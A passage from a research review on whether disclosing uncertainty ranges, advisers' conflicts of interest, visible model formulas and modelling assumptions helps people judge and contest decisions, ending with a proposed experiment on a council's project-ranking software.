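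| | Numerical range | Words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.45 | +1.17 |
| Trust in the number | −0.17 (could be chance) | −0.75 |
| Trust in the report's writers | +0.02 (could be chance) | −0.28 |

In a second experiment, the words no longer reduced trust in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) later tested ranges around COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. The ranges may have slightly lowered trust in the numbers, but didn't affect trust in their source.

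This suggests that the council can publish a range without losing much trust. It doesn't show that residents would use the range well, because neither study measured decisions. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, doubling the width of the range didn't make the number seem significantly more uncertain, perhaps because readers had nothing to compare it with. A notice giving the number of votes needed to change the winner would be easier to interpret.

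### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment with 147 students in which estimators judged the value of six jars of coins, each jar holding between $10 and $30. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, and advisers who had held the jars suggested a value. Estimators earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high.

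| | Adviser paid for accuracy, and estimator told | Adviser paid for high estimates, estimator not told | Adviser paid for high estimates, estimator told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice (true average: $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimators' average pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the advice by $4, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, so they ended up with larger errors. Hiding the conflict did no harm, because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice happened to correct for this.

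A follow-up with 261 people, described in Cain's dissertation of the same name, avoided that problem by using the prices of four local houses, which people could judge fairly well. Advisers whose conflict was hidden suggested prices about 24% too high on average, compared with about 34% for those who had to disclose it. The recipients now discounted the advice significantly more, but disclosure still had a similar effect on their earnings.

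*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, tests two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel that disclosure gives them permission to be selfish. Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying.

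The parallel with modelling assumptions is only partial. A published formula doesn't change when a warning is added, though the salesperson who presents it can exaggerate in response. A modeller who has written "assumes fixed preferences" might also feel less need to replace the assumption, but nobody appears to have tested this. The coin estimators knew which way the advice was biased but had to guess by how much. The council's notice about benefit and cost avoids this difficulty because it lists the projects that would win under the other formula.

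### A visible formula

The best-known experiments on showing people a model's workings are by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. The simpler version of the model was

price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet.

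Some participants saw the model's formula and its predictions, while others saw only the same predictions. The simple version of the formula used two facts about each apartment, and the more complicated version used eight. The first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, measured understanding by asking them to guess what the model would predict. Those who saw the simple formula did much better, by about 0.9 standard deviations. They did not follow the model's predictions more closely, although they would have done better on typical apartments by accepting them.

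The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices, the gap was about 0.3 standard deviations.

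The formula contained the behavioural assumption that buyers will pay as much for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment as for a second one in a family home. Participants could see that the formula added $350,000 per bathroom, but nobody told them about the assumption. This supports the distinction between publishing a formula and explaining its assumptions.

Two further experiments suggest how to avoid the harm. When 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, those with the visible formula did no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the last experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which improved their estimates. Without the message, people with the visible formula again did worse on two odd apartments, by about 0.35 standard deviations. The message closed this gap for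 one apartment and roughly halved it for the other, where the remaining difference could be due to chance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had overloaded people with numbers, so they overlooked the odd layout.

### Readers who check a tool for others

The visible formula did help the researchers themselves. They used it to design apartments that the model would overprice, which they say would have been much harder with a hidden model. They could then write a warning that helped ordinary users. A parents' association could likewise use a visible formula to find a model's errors and warn residents about them.

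Most experiments don't test disclosure to auditors, because the people who read the disclosure are also the ones who act on it, and they have only a few minutes to do both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, criticises the heavy use of paid online participants and finds that about a third of the studies used simulated AI. An auditor who has a week to study the disclosure and a professional reputation to protect may behave quite differently from these participants.

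There is little evidence on documents for professionals. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Anamaria Crisan and colleagues in which interactive model cards helped users understand how a model behaves. Understanding doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) varied how much 420 American doctors learned about an AI tool in written scenarios. They measured the doctors' confidence and opinions of the tool, which can't show whether the information helped anyone recognise bad advice. This is a serious gap because a scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians often couldn't reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations sometimes helped them and sometimes made them accept more errors.

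Checking a list of assumptions may not take long. To test Wu's tool, two experienced programmers independently reviewed 111 assumptions in about four hours each, roughly two minutes per assumption, and agreed 99% of the time on whether each was real. Judging whether residents' preferences are stable would take longer, because the evidence isn't in the code.

Ordinary users may care more about whether someone competent has checked a tool than about its details. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, patients read labels for an AI cardiology device. Oversight by their doctor and approval by a regulator were among the facts that most increased their trust in the device and their willingness to use it. Patients can reasonably rely on such checks, as long as the doctor and the regulator know what the device assumes.

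Even an explanation designed for ordinary users can confuse them. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) watched seven people use a chatbot that recommends laptops and explains its ranking on request. Several liked the idea of the explanation, but it caused the most serious problem in the study. Councils should run a small test like this on any notice for residents before printing it.

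### A trial of the fixed-preferences notice

The table shows which of the three outcomes the main experiments measured.

| Experiment | Understanding | Reliance | Contesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Van der Bles and colleagues | Only how uncertain a number seemed | No, only trust | No |
| Cain and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
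| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |

An experiment with a civic tool was somewhat closer to the council's situation. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 students to draft policies that would win broad support. A language model predicted how 90 real interviewees would react to each draft. Half the students saw only how support changed, and the rest could also hear interviewees' reasons in their own voices. Students who heard the reasons reported understanding other people's perspectives better, and their drafts acknowledged more points of view. But the researchers didn't vary what students learned about the model's assumptions, such as the assumption that an old interview can predict someone's view of a new proposal.

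A direct test could use the council's software. Participants would play councillors in eight invented towns. In each town, the software recommends a list of projects based on an October survey, and the vote is in March. In four towns little happens in between. In the other four, a campaign or public meeting changes enough minds to make the recommendation wrong. Participants read some local news and then either accept the list or pay for a new survey. The researchers would randomly assign them to see one of these:

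- the recommendation alone
- the recommendation and an equally long notice about data protection, to check whether extra text is itself distracting
- the recommendation and "This list assumes that residents want what they wanted in October"
- the same sentence followed by "If 6% of residents have switched from the gym to the library, the library should replace it"

To measure understanding, the researchers could ask participants what the software would recommend after a particular campaign. They should also ask something the notice doesn't cover, such as how the software treats people who skipped the survey. The interviews in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used questions like this to find out whether people notice that an explanation leaves out the answer or make one up.

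When measuring reliance, the researchers should report decisions in the quiet towns and the changed towns separately, so that general suspicion isn't mistaken for good judgement. If people without a notice catch half of the bad recommendations, about 390 people per group, or 1,560 in all, would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, even if each person judges only one changed town. Real councillors are harder to recruit, but a smaller group of them would show whether the results apply to people who do this work.

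To measure contesting, researchers could have participants write an objection instead of just rejecting the list. An official who doesn't know which notice each participant saw would decide whether the objection justifies a change. The researchers should also count unfounded objections, since a notice that produces 50 of them and one good one may not be worth the official's time.

A second stage would test whether disclosure helps checkers. Journalists and residents' groups would get the software for a day, half with a full assumptions record and half without, and the researchers would count the real faults each half found. New participants would then judge the same towns after reading either the checkers' warnings or the original notice, to show which helps them more.
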